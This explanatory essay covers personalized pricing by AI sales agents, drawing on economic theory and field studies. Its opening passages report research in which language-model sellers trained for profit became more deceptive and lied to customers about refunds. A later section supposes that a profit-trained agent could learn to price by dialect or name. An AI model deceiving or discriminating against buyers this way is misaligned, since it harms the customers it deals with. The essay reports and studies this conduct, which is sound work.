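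The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% is how far Llama's win rate rose above 50% after training by imitation alone. The 14.0% is the relative rise from 2.28% to 2.60% with the other method, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen became more misleading without selling noticeably better. These results are a reason to check how sales training changes a model, but they don't show that a model must become less honest to sell more.

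Training for profit had a larger effect in *Used Car Salesbots*. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to maximize its profit as a seller, and its prices rose by 35% to 47% of the gains from trade, depending on the training method. It also became less honest. An AI judge rated how honest agents were about their own price limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, and the model's score fell by up to 0.72. Even without this training, agents that knew both sides' limits scored only between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they usually misled without quite lying. They still got less than half of the gains from trade.

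With one of the methods, the average price ended up above the buyer's limit because the buyer agent agreed to deals that lost money. The limit was a number in the agent's instructions and never changed, so the seller had not raised the buyer's willingness to pay.

Other tests suggest that a commercial incentive doesn't make every model dishonest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put 18 models in customer-service roles where the company would gain by denying customers something they were owed, such as a refund. The researchers first checked that each model knew the customer was entitled to it. With a business incentive but no instruction to lie, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in slightly more than half of cases. On average, the models lied in about a quarter of cases without the instruction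 and 69% with it.

In the same study, further training that favored the company did not significantly increase lying, and training for honesty reduced it. The training experiments covered only a few open models, and refund disputes differ from sales conversations. But a firm's choice of model and whether it trains for honesty as well as sales clearly matter.

The simulated customers' trust had little effect on how often the models lied, but it did affect how often the customers caught the lies. Among the 11 models that lied most, customers who started with low trust caught 72% of the lies the models told without being instructed to lie, compared with 32% for customers who started with high trust. The researchers had programmed the trusting customers to check fewer claims, so these figures don't measure how often real shoppers would be fooled. If real shoppers also check less when they trust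 an agent, rapport would help a dishonest seller even if it never led anyone to reveal a price limit.

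## In theory, who gains and who loses when prices follow willingness to pay?

A seller without competitors profits from knowing more about what its buyers would pay, as long as they don't change their behavior in response. Depending on what the seller knows, buyers as a group may gain nothing from their purchases or may do better than under a single price. Competition often helps buyers, and well-informed competitors can end up charging less than uninformed ones.

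### One price, or a price for each buyer

Suppose the software license from earlier, which costs nothing to supply, has 18 possible buyers. Six value it at $10, six at $20 and six at $30. If all 18 got a copy, the gains from trade would be $360.

A seller that charges everyone the same price does best at $20. Twelve people buy, for a profit of $240, while a price of $10 or $30 would bring in only $180. Each of the $30 buyers is $10 better off, so consumer surplus is $60. The $10 buyers don't buy, so the remaining $60 of possible gains is lost.

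Under perfect price discrimination, everyone buys, the seller makes $360 and consumer surplus is zero. Total gains are $60 higher than with a single price. The seller's profit is $120 higher, because the seller gets that $60 plus the $60 that the $30 buyers kept under the single price.

If the seller can only pick up hints, the result falls between these two cases. Suppose these buyers say "I need it tonight" and "money is tight" as often as in the earlier example. On average, profit rises to $270 and consumer surplus falls to $42. The total rises from $300 to $312 because new sales to $10 buyers add more than the seller loses when $20 buyers mention urgency, are quoted $30, and don't buy.

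The total gain to buyers and the seller can also fall. Pigou showed this in 1920 for two groups with straight-line demand that would both buy at a single price. Charging the groups different prices doesn't change how many units the seller sells, but some units go to people who value them less than the people who would have bought them at the single price.

### Groups that help buyers

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proves that buyers can also gain from what a seller knows, even without competition. Suppose the seller can tell only which of three groups each buyer belongs to.

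| Group | $10 buyers | $20 buyers | $30 buyers | Revenue at $10 | Revenue at $20 | Revenue at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | $30 | $60 | $60 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | $30 | $60 | $0 |

In group A, the seller earns the same at all three prices, so it is willing to charge $10. In groups B and C, it is willing to charge $20. Everyone then buys, profit is still $240, and consumer surplus doubles to $120. The method mixes just enough high-value buyers with the low-value ones that the seller loses nothing by charging the low price.

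With the same information, the seller could instead charge $30 in groups A and B and still make a profit of $240. Only nine people would then buy, and consumer surplus would be zero.

| | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for all | $240 | $60 | $300 |
| Perfect price discrimination | $360 | $0 | $360 |
| Two hints from conversation | $270 | $42 | $312 |
| Three groups, lowest acceptable prices | $240 | $120 | $360 |
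| Three groups, highest acceptable prices | $240 | $0 | $240 |

The good result for buyers doesn't depend on the seller breaking ties in their favor. If one $30 buyer is moved out of group A and combined with groups B and C, the seller makes $110 from group A at $10 and less at any other price. It makes the most from the combined group at $20. Total profit is $250 and consumer surplus is $110.

However the buyers are grouped, consumer surplus can't be negative, because nobody has to buy. Profit can't fall below $240, because the seller can always ignore the groups and charge everyone $20. The two together can't exceed $360. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved that every combination of surplus and profit within these limits is possible under some grouping. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found counterexamples to a secondary claim about merging groups that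 face the same price, but the main theorem still holds.

When a seller has information about its buyers, whether they gain or lose depends on how finely the information divides them into groups and what the seller does with it.

### Who would choose such a grouping?

A seller that controls the conversation has no reason to stop asking questions once it knows a buyer is in group A. If a few more questions revealed what each of the 12 buyers in that group would pay, its revenue from them would rise from $120 to $220. The grouping that is best for buyers therefore requires the seller not to learn what each of them would pay, even though it could find out by asking.

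In a 2013 draft of their paper, Bergemann and colleagues consider an internet company that holds data on buyers. If it sells the data to sellers who want to price discriminate, it will want to sell as much detail as possible. But if it put buyers first, because of regulation or its own long-term plans, it could release only enough information for sellers to sort buyers into groups that benefit them. A marketplace that runs one sales agent for thousands of merchants could similarly decide what the agent passes on.

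Bergemann and colleagues point out that buyers would still have a reason to misreport what they would pay, even to an intermediary acting in their interest. The grouping puts four of the $30 buyers in group A, where they pay $10, and two in group B, where they pay $20. If buyers could choose their own group, those two would also join group A, and the seller's best price there would rise to $30.

Selling several versions of a product also limits how much buyers can gain from grouping. According to the literature review in *Screening and Segmenting* (2024), Haghpanah and Siegel found in 2022 that if a seller who doesn't group buyers would offer several versions, no grouping can give buyers all of the gains above the seller's original profit. In a 2023 paper, they found that there is nearly always some grouping that helps buyers.

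How much buyers can gain also depends on the mix of buyers. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, Tekdir (2026) calculated the most buyers could gain if we know only the highest value anyone places on the good. If that value is $30, average consumer surplus can't exceed $30 divided by *e* (about 2.718), or roughly $11 per buyer. A market that reaches this maximum can do so without price discrimination. In the 18-buyer market, even the best grouping gives buyers an average of $6.67.

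### When sellers compete

Suppose a rival offers the same 18 buyers a program that also costs nothing to supply but is worth $6 less to each of them. The rival would take almost any price rather than lose a sale, so the first seller can't charge anyone more than about $6. It no longer gains anything by learning that a buyer would pay $30 if there were no other program. The buyers pay $108 in total and keep the other $252 of the program's value to them.

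Information becomes useful again when buyers disagree about which product is better. Suppose two music apps cost nothing to supply and everyone will buy one of them. Tastes are spread evenly, from people who would pay $20 extra for app A over app B to people who would pay $20 extra for B.

If each firm sets a single price, both charge $20. A firm that cut its price by $1 would win another fortieth of the market, worth about 50 cents per person in the market. But it would lose $1 on each of its existing customers, who are half the market, so the loss would also be 50 cents per person.

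If both firms know everyone's tastes, they compete for each person separately. Firm B will cut its price to zero for someone who prefers A by $6, so A can charge that person $6. The average price falls to $10, and nobody pays more than $20.

This is a version of the model in Thisse and Vives (1988), *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*. In their model, both firms choose to price discriminate, even though both might make more money with uniform prices. A firm that kept uniform prices would lose customers to a rival that made them targeted offers. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, suggests that this is why some firms publicly commit to no-haggle pricing.

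### When competition isn't enough

The even spread of tastes makes the result look better for buyers than it usually is. In *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, Rhodes and Zhou (2024) studied a more general model with any number of firms. If most people have only a mild preference, firms that charge everyone the same price compete hard for them, and that price falls below $20. Personalized prices depend only on each buyer's own tastes, so they stay the same. People with a strong preference for one app then pay more under personalized pricing than under a single price.

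Buyers as a group still gain if everyone buys at the single price and the distribution of tastes is log-concave (roughly, it has one peak and no heavy tails). They can lose if the single price leaves some people out. Suppose apps A and B each cost $8 to supply, and two buyers both value A at $30. The first values B at $25, so buying B at $8 would leave them $17 better off, and A has to drop its price to $13 to match that. The second values B at only $5 and will never get a worthwhile offer from B, so A charges them the full $30.

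Rhodes and Zhou simulated markets with two firms and raised the cost of supply so that fewer people bought. Personalized pricing started to hurt buyers as a group once a single price would have kept 18%, 24% or 29% of them from buying, depending on how their valuations were distributed. Adding firms helped buyers in most cases. With the cost held constant, buyers lost under one distribution if there were fewer than seven firms, and under another only if there were fewer than three. Under a third, they lost regardless of the number of firms.

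CCIA cites this work to defend personalized grocery prices, arguing that nearly everyone buys groceries. That is true of food in general, but many people skip a particular product because of its price. Rhodes and Zhou call the case in which some people don't buy "arguably more realistic". A shopper who can reach only one supermarket also can't use a competing offer.

Both previous examples assume that the firms are equally well informed. Rhodes and Zhou point out that Amazon knows far more about shoppers than the small merchants that sell similar products on its site. When only some firms can personalize prices, buyers can be worse off than if all firms or none could. The informed firm can win over people who would have preferred a competitor's product, so more buyers end up with a product that suits them less. Rhodes and Zhou suggest that in markets where most people buy, buyers could benefit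 if regulators made the informed firm share its data or stopped it from personalizing prices.

A sales agent often learns more about what a buyer thinks of its own product than about what the buyer thinks of rival products. But Rhodes and Zhou show that if buyers' valuations of different products are unrelated, firms that know only the valuation of their own product make the same profit on average as firms that know all of them. Their model assumes that every firm makes the buyer an offer, whereas a buyer who has been chatting with one shop's agent may not have heard from any other.

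"Have you looked anywhere else?" may be the most valuable question a sales agent can ask, because the answer helps the seller tell whether a buyer would consider a competitor. In *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, Tekdir (2026) studied two firms whose buyers are either captive, meaning they will consider only one firm, or contested, meaning they will consider both. For any given level of total profit, buyers do worst when the firms can tell the two types apart perfectly. When the firms can't, they have to give captive buyers some of the benefit of their competition for contested buyers.

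In the long run, personalized pricing can also affect how many firms enter a market. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, a new firm that personalizes prices earns exactly what its product adds to the total gains, so the right number of firms enter. Buyers are better off than with uniform prices if entry continues until profits are zero, but they may not be if there are only a few firms. For example, if a market has room for just one firm under either type of pricing, buyers prefer uniform prices.

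### Posing as a poorer buyer

The discussion so far has assumed that buyers don't try to hide how much they would pay. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) models buyers who know that the seller uses what they reveal, and who can pretend to value the good less. In one example, a well-off shopper buys the cheaper of two water bottles to avoid looking rich. The shopper gets a worse bottle, and the shop loses the sale of a better one.

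Their model applies here if we leave out the $10 buyers and keep the six $20 buyers and six $30 buyers. Suppose that posing as a $20 buyer costs a $30 buyer $3, perhaps because the agent then gives worse advice, and costs the seller $2. If the seller always sets prices by the buyers' signals, a $30 buyer can pay $20 instead of $30 by pretending, so all six pretend. Everyone then pays $20, as they would if the seller ignored the signals, but the pretense costs the six buyers a total of $18 and the seller $12.

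| What the seller does with the signals | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | $240 | $60 |
| Always uses them | $228 | $42 |
| Uses them for 30% of buyers, chosen at random | $258 | $42 |

The seller does best by promising to use the signals only some of the time. If it uses them 30% of the time, an honest buyer willing to pay $30 expects to lose $3, the same as the cost of pretending, so the buyer gains nothing by pretending. If the seller can't promise a particular percentage but can promise to ignore the signals completely, it still does better by ignoring them than by using them every time.

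Getting buyers to believe it is difficult, as it is with a promise to hold firm on price. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a data broker could publish how often a seller asks for data on its customers. They also show that a seller can build a reputation over many sales if buyers can see its past prices. Both are harder when the seller quotes every price in a private chat.

### Choosing what to reveal

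A buyer can also choose to share information to get a better price. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) studies buyers who can withhold information but can't lie, and who can back up what they disclose with evidence such as a student card or a purchase history.

When a seller has no competitors, buyers never benefit from being given a choice between revealing everything and revealing nothing. A buyer who reveals everything pays what the good is worth to them and gains nothing. In the 18-buyer market, the $30 buyers would therefore stay silent, and the seller would have no reason to charge silent buyers less than $20. The seller could also assume that anyone who stays silent is a $30 buyer and charge them $30. Buyers as a group would then gain nothing, whether they revealed everything or stayed silent.

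Partial evidence of what buyers are willing to pay can help both buyers and the seller. Suppose buyers' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and the good costs nothing to supply. The best single price is $50. Now suppose everyone who values the good at less than $50 can prove it without revealing the exact amount. The seller's best price for that group is $25, and the rest still pay $50. Buyers who value the good at between $25 and $50 gain, nobody loses and the seller earns more.

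Finer groups help further, because if buyers can prove they are in the top half, the next quarter, the next eighth and so on, the seller charges each group its lowest valuation and everybody buys.

| | Average profit per buyer | Average consumer surplus per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Single price of $50 | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| Discount for those who prove a value below $50 | $31.25 | $15.63 |
| Groups that halve in size each time | $33.33 | $16.67 |

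Ali and colleagues liken this to discounts for students, pensioners and people on benefits, where a university or a government vouches for the buyer. Nobody vouches for a buyer who types "I'm a student" to a chatbot. Their review of earlier work includes one case where such unverified talk helps. Hidir and Vellodi found in 2021 that if a seller can tailor the product to the buyer, talk can improve the match without the seller taking all the gains.

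When sellers compete, even all-or-nothing disclosure can help buyers, provided they can tell one firm and not the other. In the music app example, someone who prefers A by $16 should reveal this to B and hide it from A. B responds with the lowest price it can offer. A can work out that the silent buyer prefers it by somewhere between $10 and $20, but not by exactly how much, so its best price is $10. People with a weaker preference reveal it to both firms and pay less than $10. The average price is $7.50, compared with $10 when both firms know every buyer's preference and $20 with uniform prices.

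This strategy would fail if a data broker sold the same file to both firms. Shopping conversations also tend to produce the opposite pattern, because people talk longest to the shop they like best.

### What haggling and hiding cost

In the 18-buyer market, perfect price discrimination adds $60 to the total gains, or $3.33 per buyer. If finding out each buyer's limit takes more than $3.33 worth of the buyer's and seller's time, the two sides are worse off overall. But the seller's profit rises by $6.67 per buyer before that cost, so if the process costs $5 per buyer, the seller will still want to do it, even if it pays the whole cost.

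An AI agent takes over almost all of the seller's work in bargaining, but the buyer still has to sit through the chat. Because the seller doesn't pay for buyers' time, it has little reason to keep the chat short, except that some buyers will otherwise leave. Failed bargains are a further loss. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to make searching and negotiating much cheaper, but also to create problems such as congestion and prices that are harder to compare. They leave open whether people will be better off overall.

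Even a small cost of providing evidence can change what buyers reveal. If Ali and colleagues' model with a single seller included such a cost, some buyers in any group that offered evidence would gain less from buying than the evidence had cost them, so they would stop offering it. The seller could then no longer sort buyers into groups and would go back to a single price.

If staying silent is instead a slight burden, and buyers must reveal everything or nothing, they all reveal everything and the seller takes all of the gains. The silent buyers who gain least from the purchase start revealing first. Those who stay silent value the good more, so the seller raises their price, and more of them reveal.

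Buyers are probably worse off staying silent with a sales agent, because they get worse advice if they hide their needs. Alavi and Nozari make a similar point about buyer agents, which must know something about their customer to be of any use.

### Do poorer buyers benefit?

A common defense of personalized pricing is that it helps people with less money. The argument has four steps:

1. Poorer people will usually pay less for the same good, because they have more pressing uses for the money.
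2. Personalized prices follow willingness to pay.
3. Poorer people will therefore pay less than richer people, and some will be able to buy things they couldn't afford at a single price.
4. A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so this is an improvement.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that buyers who pay less are better off. Under perfect price discrimination, the $10 buyers finally get the software, but they pay exactly what it is worth to them. The Sling, a publication on competition policy, argues that a shopper who is charged $2.65 for a dozen eggs, the most they would pay, is no better off than if they had kept the money. On this view, only the company gains, unless the government taxes the extra profit and gives it back to consumers.

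The objection applies fully only when the seller knows each buyer's exact limit. In the example with valuations up to $100, the discount price of $25 leaves many of the new buyers better off. A seller with rough information may therefore help poorer buyers when a seller with perfect information would not. But these gains depend on the seller not learning more, and that is hard to guarantee when its agent can keep asking questions.

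The second step can fail when sellers compete. The price a buyer is charged then depends on how much they prefer one product to the next best, not on how much they would pay for either. Rhodes and Zhou note that people who value both products highly, who are probably richer, can pay less under personalized pricing than under a single price.

### Charging people for needing something

The first step has exceptions too, and they lead to the main argument on the other side:

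1. People are sometimes willing to pay a lot because they badly need something or can't get it elsewhere.
2. It is unfair to charge them more for that.
3. A seller that sets prices by willingness to pay does charge them more.

A poor tenant whose heater breaks in January, and who has no car to reach a second shop, may be willing to pay more for a new one than a rich customer who has a fireplace and three shops nearby. When a buyer says "I need it tonight," a sales agent can't easily tell whether that buyer is rich and in a hurry or poor and in trouble, and a seller interested only in profit has no reason to find out.

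A defender of personalized pricing can reply that single prices also hurt people in need. If the tenant has only $40 to spend, their willingness to pay is at most $40, however cold the flat is, so they go without at a single price of $60. A seller who knew this would lower the price. Willingness to pay depends on both need and money, so charging by it will sometimes help the poor and sometimes exploit them.

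Competition weakens the argument from need but not the argument from lack of alternatives. If several shops nearby sell the same heater, the tenant's urgency doesn't raise the price much, because a shop that charges more risks losing the sale to another. The unfairness is therefore worst for captive buyers, who also do badly in the models of competition above.

### Equal treatment and candor

Some people object to personalized pricing even if it helps the poor, because they think two people who buy the same thing at the same time should pay the same price if it costs the same to supply. This principle would also rule out student discounts, which few people mind. A defender could answer that a student discount is public, applies to every student and doesn't depend on the buyer's conversation with the sales agent.

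Equal treatment can conflict with helping buyers as a group. When the seller uses the three groups that double consumer surplus, some buyers willing to pay $30 pay $10 and others pay $20, for reasons unrelated to what they deserve. With a single price, buyers who value the good equally pay the same, but six people can't buy it.

Prices set in conversation depend on what the seller can work out about the buyer and what the buyer agrees to, so they don't strictly follow willingness to pay. A buyer who mentions urgency or concedes quickly can pay more than someone with the same maximum price who does neither. Anyone who defends personalized pricing on the grounds that poor people have lower maximum prices would therefore also have to show that poor people are no worse at hiding them.

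## What has happened where personalized prices and haggling have been measured?

In the best field experiment on personalized prices, a recruitment website earned about 10% more with them than with a single higher price. Most other figures come from simulations, in which buyers usually lose as a group even when most of them pay less. In studies of haggling between people, sellers have quoted higher prices to some groups than to others. No public evidence shows a firm setting individual prices based on what buyers reveal about themselves in chat.

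### Prices based on browsing history

Shiller (2020) used simulations to estimate how much more profit Netflix could have made by charging each customer a different price. The estimated gain was 12.99% with prices based on web browsing and 0.25% with prices based only on demographics. Netflix never charged these prices.

*Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016), an earlier draft, describes the method. The data covered 61,312 computer users and their visits to 4,788 websites in 2006, when Netflix rented out DVDs by mail. A model used these visits to estimate each person's chance of subscribing to Netflix. For example, Netflix could profitably have charged more to people who visited Amazon or Wikipedia. Some customers would have paid almost twice as much as others for the same plan.

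Everyone in the data faced the same Netflix prices, so the data don't show how customers would react to different ones. Shiller inferred their reactions by assuming that Netflix had already chosen its most profitable prices. If it hadn't, the estimated gains from personalized pricing could be wrong.

### An experiment with real prices

A company's price can be far from the most profitable one. In 2015 ZipRecruiter, a website where employers look for job applicants, charged small employers $99 a month. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), Dubé and Misra report two experiments they ran with the company. In the first, 7,867 potential customers each saw one of ten prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random. Charging $199 instead of $99 reduced sales by only about a quarter. Dubé and Misra estimated that the most profitable single price was $327.

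Before seeing a price, customers had to answer questions about their company and the job they wanted to fill, such as its location and whether it came with medical insurance. Dubé and Misra used these answers and the results of the first experiment to calculate a price for each customer. They then tested the personalized prices, capped at $499, on new customers.

| | $99 for everyone | $249 for everyone | Personalized prices |
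|---|---|---|---|
| Potential customers | 1,360 | 1,430 | 2,485 |
| Share who bought | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Revenue per potential customer | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |

ZipRecruiter earned 84% more revenue with personalized prices than with its old $99 price, but about four-fifths of that gain came from charging more overall. Compared with charging everyone $249, personalized prices raised revenue by 10%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069). An extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so the extra revenue was nearly all profit.

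The effects on consumer surplus come from Dubé and Misra's model, because the experiment recorded only whether customers bought. Without the $499 limit, the model's prices ran from $126 to $6,292. Compared with a single price of $327, 63% of customers would have paid less, but consumer surplus would have fallen by 25% because the customers willing to pay the most would have lost more than everyone else gained.

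Compared with the hypothetical price of $327, personalized prices benefited 63% of customers. None of them was lower than the $99 that ZipRecruiter had previously charged, so Mary Sullivan was wrong to write in The Wall Street Journal that 60% of shoppers got offers below "the previous uniform price" (quoted in The Week's *Retail*, 2026). The median personalized price was $277, so at least half of the customers would also have paid more than $249, the price that ZipRecruiter adopted for everyone.

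A simulation of ride-hailing produced a similar split between winners and losers. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* reports that prices based on riders' sensitivity to cost and waiting times would leave 62.5% of riders better off than uniform prices. Riders who didn't mind paying more for a shorter wait would be worse off. Every figure in the table comparing the studies is simulated except the one marked as real.

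| Personalized prices | Compared with | Profit | Consumer surplus | Buyers who gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, browsing data | Non-personalized prices | +13% | −1.8% (2016 draft) | Not given |
| ZipRecruiter, no limit | $327 for everyone | +19% | −25% | 63% |
| ZipRecruiter, $499 limit | $327 for everyone | +8% | −2% | 63% |
| ZipRecruiter, $499 limit | $249 for everyone | +10% (real prices) | −11% | Half at most |
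| Ride-hailing | Uniform prices | +8% | −2% to −3% | 62.5% |

ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, and those willing to pay more tended to be larger, with about 20 employees rather than 10. Someone who cares more about the customers who gain least from the service might therefore accept a fall in customers' total gain. Personalized prices did better than a uniform price of $327 on two measures that give those customers extra weight.

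Dubé and Misra also simulated what would happen if ZipRecruiter could use only some of the answers. In several cases, buyers as a group did even worse than when the company used all of them. As in the theory of grouping, giving the seller less information doesn't always help buyers.

The ZipRecruiter experiment resembles a sales conversation more than the Netflix study does, because customers described themselves before they saw a price. Dubé and Misra give three reasons to expect honest answers. ZipRecruiter used the answers to find suitable applicants, so lying would have made the service worse. The company didn't publish its prices, so few customers would have known that they varied. And the formula had 133 variables, so customers could hardly have worked out which answers would get them a discount. All three reasons could apply to a sales agent that gives advice and quotes prices in private.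 But ZipRecruiter's form asked fixed questions, so the experiment can't show how much more a seller would earn by talking with customers.

### What car dealers charged different people

In 1995, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman published the best-known test of human haggling. Testers made about 300 visits to new-car dealers in the Chicago area and bargained from the same scripts. The testers were similar in age and education and differed mainly in race and sex.

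| Tester | Opening offer, compared with white men | Final offer, compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| White women | $110 higher | $92 higher |
| Black women | $319 higher | $410 higher |
| Black men | $935 higher | $1,100 higher |

Most of the gap for black men was already there in the opening offer. Ayres and Siegelman thought dealers might have been guessing what each group would pay, but their evidence didn't clearly favor any one explanation. Dubé and Misra cite a similar 2004 finding by John List that sports card dealers used minority status as a clue to willingness to pay.

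These results fit poorly with the argument that personalized prices help poorer people. Black Americans had lower incomes on average than white Americans, but the dealers quoted them higher prices. A dealer who thinks a buyer has little information or few alternatives may ask for more even if the buyer has less money.

A text-based agent can't see a buyer's face, but it may have the buyer's name and delivery address, and it can detect dialect. If any of these predicts who will accept a high price, an agent trained only to maximize profit could learn to use it without anyone telling it to.

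### How price information narrows the gaps

Fiona Scott Morton, Florian Zettelmeyer and Jorge Silva-Risso studied actual car purchases in California in a 2003 paper. Among buyers who didn't use an online referral service, black and Hispanic buyers paid about 2% more than others. Differences in income, education and the cost of shopping around explained about 65% of that gap. Among buyers who used Autobytel, a website that referred them to dealers, minority buyers paid nearly the same as white buyers.

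People chose whether to use Autobytel, so its users may have been better bargainers anyway. The radiator experiment, in which naming a price closed the gap between men and women, avoids this problem because the researchers decided what each caller would say.

An agent that adapts to how people talk could therefore charge less to buyers who sound well informed. This would help anyone who has looked up the going rate, whatever their sex or race. But it would hurt people who struggle to sound confident, perhaps because they are writing in a second language, even if they know just as much.

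### Millions of negotiations on eBay

eBay's Best Offer feature lets a buyer propose a price below the listed one, which the seller can accept, refuse or counter. Matthew Backus and colleagues analyzed bargaining over more than 25 million listings in a 2020 paper. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement. In many of the others, the two sides gave ground gradually, and each tended to concede more when the other did. People were also unusually likely to propose or accept the midpoint between the last two offers.

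A sales agent could exploit this habit by asking for more. If a buyer offers $60 for a chair, the midpoint is $80 when the seller asks for $100 and $90 when the seller asks for $120. The agent wouldn't need to know the buyer's limit to gain that $10, although a higher asking price could also drive the buyer away.

The numbers people choose when bargaining can also reveal how eager they are to make a deal. In a 2019 paper, Backus, Thomas Blake and Steven Tadelis found that eBay sellers who listed items at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower than sellers who listed at nearby, more precise prices, but were more likely to sell. They interpret the round number as a sign that a seller wants a quick sale. An agent might draw a similar inference from a buyer who offers $200 rather than $187, but the study covered only sellers' listings.

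Conversation can also help both sides. Backus and other colleagues found that more negotiations ended in a deal after eBay's German site began letting people attach messages to their offers. A sales agent that talks with buyers might therefore complete some sales that would fail if the two sides exchanged only numbers.

### Do language models quote different prices to different people?

Researchers could repeat the car dealer test with an AI seller by sending it the same messages under different names or in different dialects and comparing the prices. No 2025 or 2026 test of an AI seller that varies the buyer's apparent sex, race or nationality has turned up.

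In the closest study, *What's in a Name?* (2024), language models advised buyers rather than acting as sellers. Researchers asked them how much to offer a seller with a particular name. GPT-4 suggested much higher opening offers for a bicycle or a car when the seller had a name associated with white Americans. Offers also differed between men's and women's names. The other models showed larger gaps.

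The differences practically vanished when the model had a number to start from. A shop could probably reduce the risk of biased opening quotes by giving its agent a list price. But if the agent can offer discounts, it might still offer bigger ones to some groups.

More recent work on other decisions gives mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several studies. In one, Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical treatment, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Other researchers found that models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to show that different cues for the same group can change a model's answers in different ways. A sales agent could therefore pass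 a test that varies only names and still treat people differently because of how they write.

Two recent studies of AI and shopping excluded these cues by design. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tests AI merchants that set a price for each customer, but identifies the customers only by number. Priyanshu and colleagues varied the wealth of their simulated users but called all of them Alex.

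### Random price tests

A seller can show shoppers different prices for the same product without knowing anything about them. In a random price test, the seller shows different prices to randomly chosen people to see how sales respond, as ZipRecruiter did in its first experiment.

The grocery delivery company Instacart says it was doing this when Consumer Reports and two campaign groups investigated its prices in 2025. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, summarizes their findings. Volunteers filled identical baskets at the same time, and the researchers analyzed results from 193 of the volunteers. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with differences of up to 23%. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7% on average.

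Because everyone shopped at the same time, changes in demand during the day can't explain these differences. But the investigation didn't show that personal data caused them. Instacart said it assigned customers to prices at random and didn't use personal or behavioral information. It later stopped offering the technology that let retailers charge different prices for the same groceries at the same time.

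A shopper who is shown the high price pays more whether that price was random or personalized. Random tests can also be a step toward personalized prices, since a firm can combine the results with what it knows about each customer. ZipRecruiter's experiments were used this way, but there is no evidence that Instacart's were.

### Group prices

Princeton Review, a US tutoring company, charged different prices in different neighborhoods, according to *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025). In 2015 the news organization ProPublica found that Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price. Prices based only on location can therefore affect ethnic groups differently.

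### Individual prices

In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, published early findings on companies that supply pricing tools and advice to other businesses (FTC, 2025). The findings were based on documents from six suppliers, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The six suppliers together had at least 250 clients, among them grocers, clothing shops and online casinos. Their tools could use information such as location, past purchases and mouse movements to target prices and discounts, or to decide which products a shopper sees first. Several suppliers claimed that their tools increased revenue by 2% to 5%.

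The 250 businesses were not necessarily all charging individual prices, because some tools set prices for whole stores and some suppliers denied that their products set prices for individuals at all. The staff's examples, such as a shop that puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of a new parent's search results, were hypothetical. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) criticized the agency for publishing such examples "rather than robust factual findings". In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies that sell directly to consumers to explain how they set prices, but it has not yet published any results.

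One of the nine is Delta Air Lines, which uses pricing software from Fetcherr, an Israeli AI company. According to UNSW Business School's *When AI knows what you'll pay*, Delta told investors it was working toward offering a price "to you, the individual". Shepardson (2025) reported that the airline planned to use the software across 20% of its domestic network by the end of 2025. Three US senators said they believed Delta would use it to charge each passenger as much as possible.

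Delta (2025) replied that the senators were wrong, and that it used the AI to inform its dynamic pricing. According to Shepardson, the airline said it had never used, tested or planned individual fares based on personal data. Members of the House complained in a later letter, published by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), that Delta had not answered the senators' substantive questions. No public evidence contradicts Delta's denial, but outsiders would find it hard to check because dynamic pricing also makes fares differ.

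### Prices based on what buyers say in chat

A buyer's words already affect the price when the sales agent haggles. Xianyu's agent, for instance, bases its counteroffers on the buyer's offers. But there is no public evidence that any firm sets individual prices using other things people reveal in chat, such as their job, urgency or way of speaking. The FTC's list of possible data sources for pricing tools includes customer support and call-tracking platforms, so information from conversations could reach a pricing tool, but the agency's early findings don't include a case in which it did.

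Such pricing could exist without anyone outside the company noticing. In *Buyer beware*, Shiller told Cardillo (2025) that he suspected firms were disguising much of their AI pricing, but he gave no examples. Researchers could check a particular shop by combining the methods used on car dealers and Instacart. Many testers would chat with its sales agent at the same time, using the same script except that half would add "I need it tonight", and the researchers would compare the prices.

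## Whose interests does the agent serve?

A sales agent serves the business that deploys it, and helps the buyer only where the two want the same thing. This is easier to see when a shop's chatbot haggles over a chair than when a marketplace's assistant presents itself as the shopper's helper, or when a buyer's own agent earns a commission on the sale. Human agents have a legal duty to put their clients first, but the law rarely imposes this duty on the firms behind shopping assistants. The companies that train the models also set limits, but not all of these companies clearly forbid the models to lie when a business orders it.

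### Who has a stake in the conversation

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild names consumers, businesses and platforms as principals that may deploy an AI agent. A sponsor and the company that trained the model can also have a stake in what the agent does.

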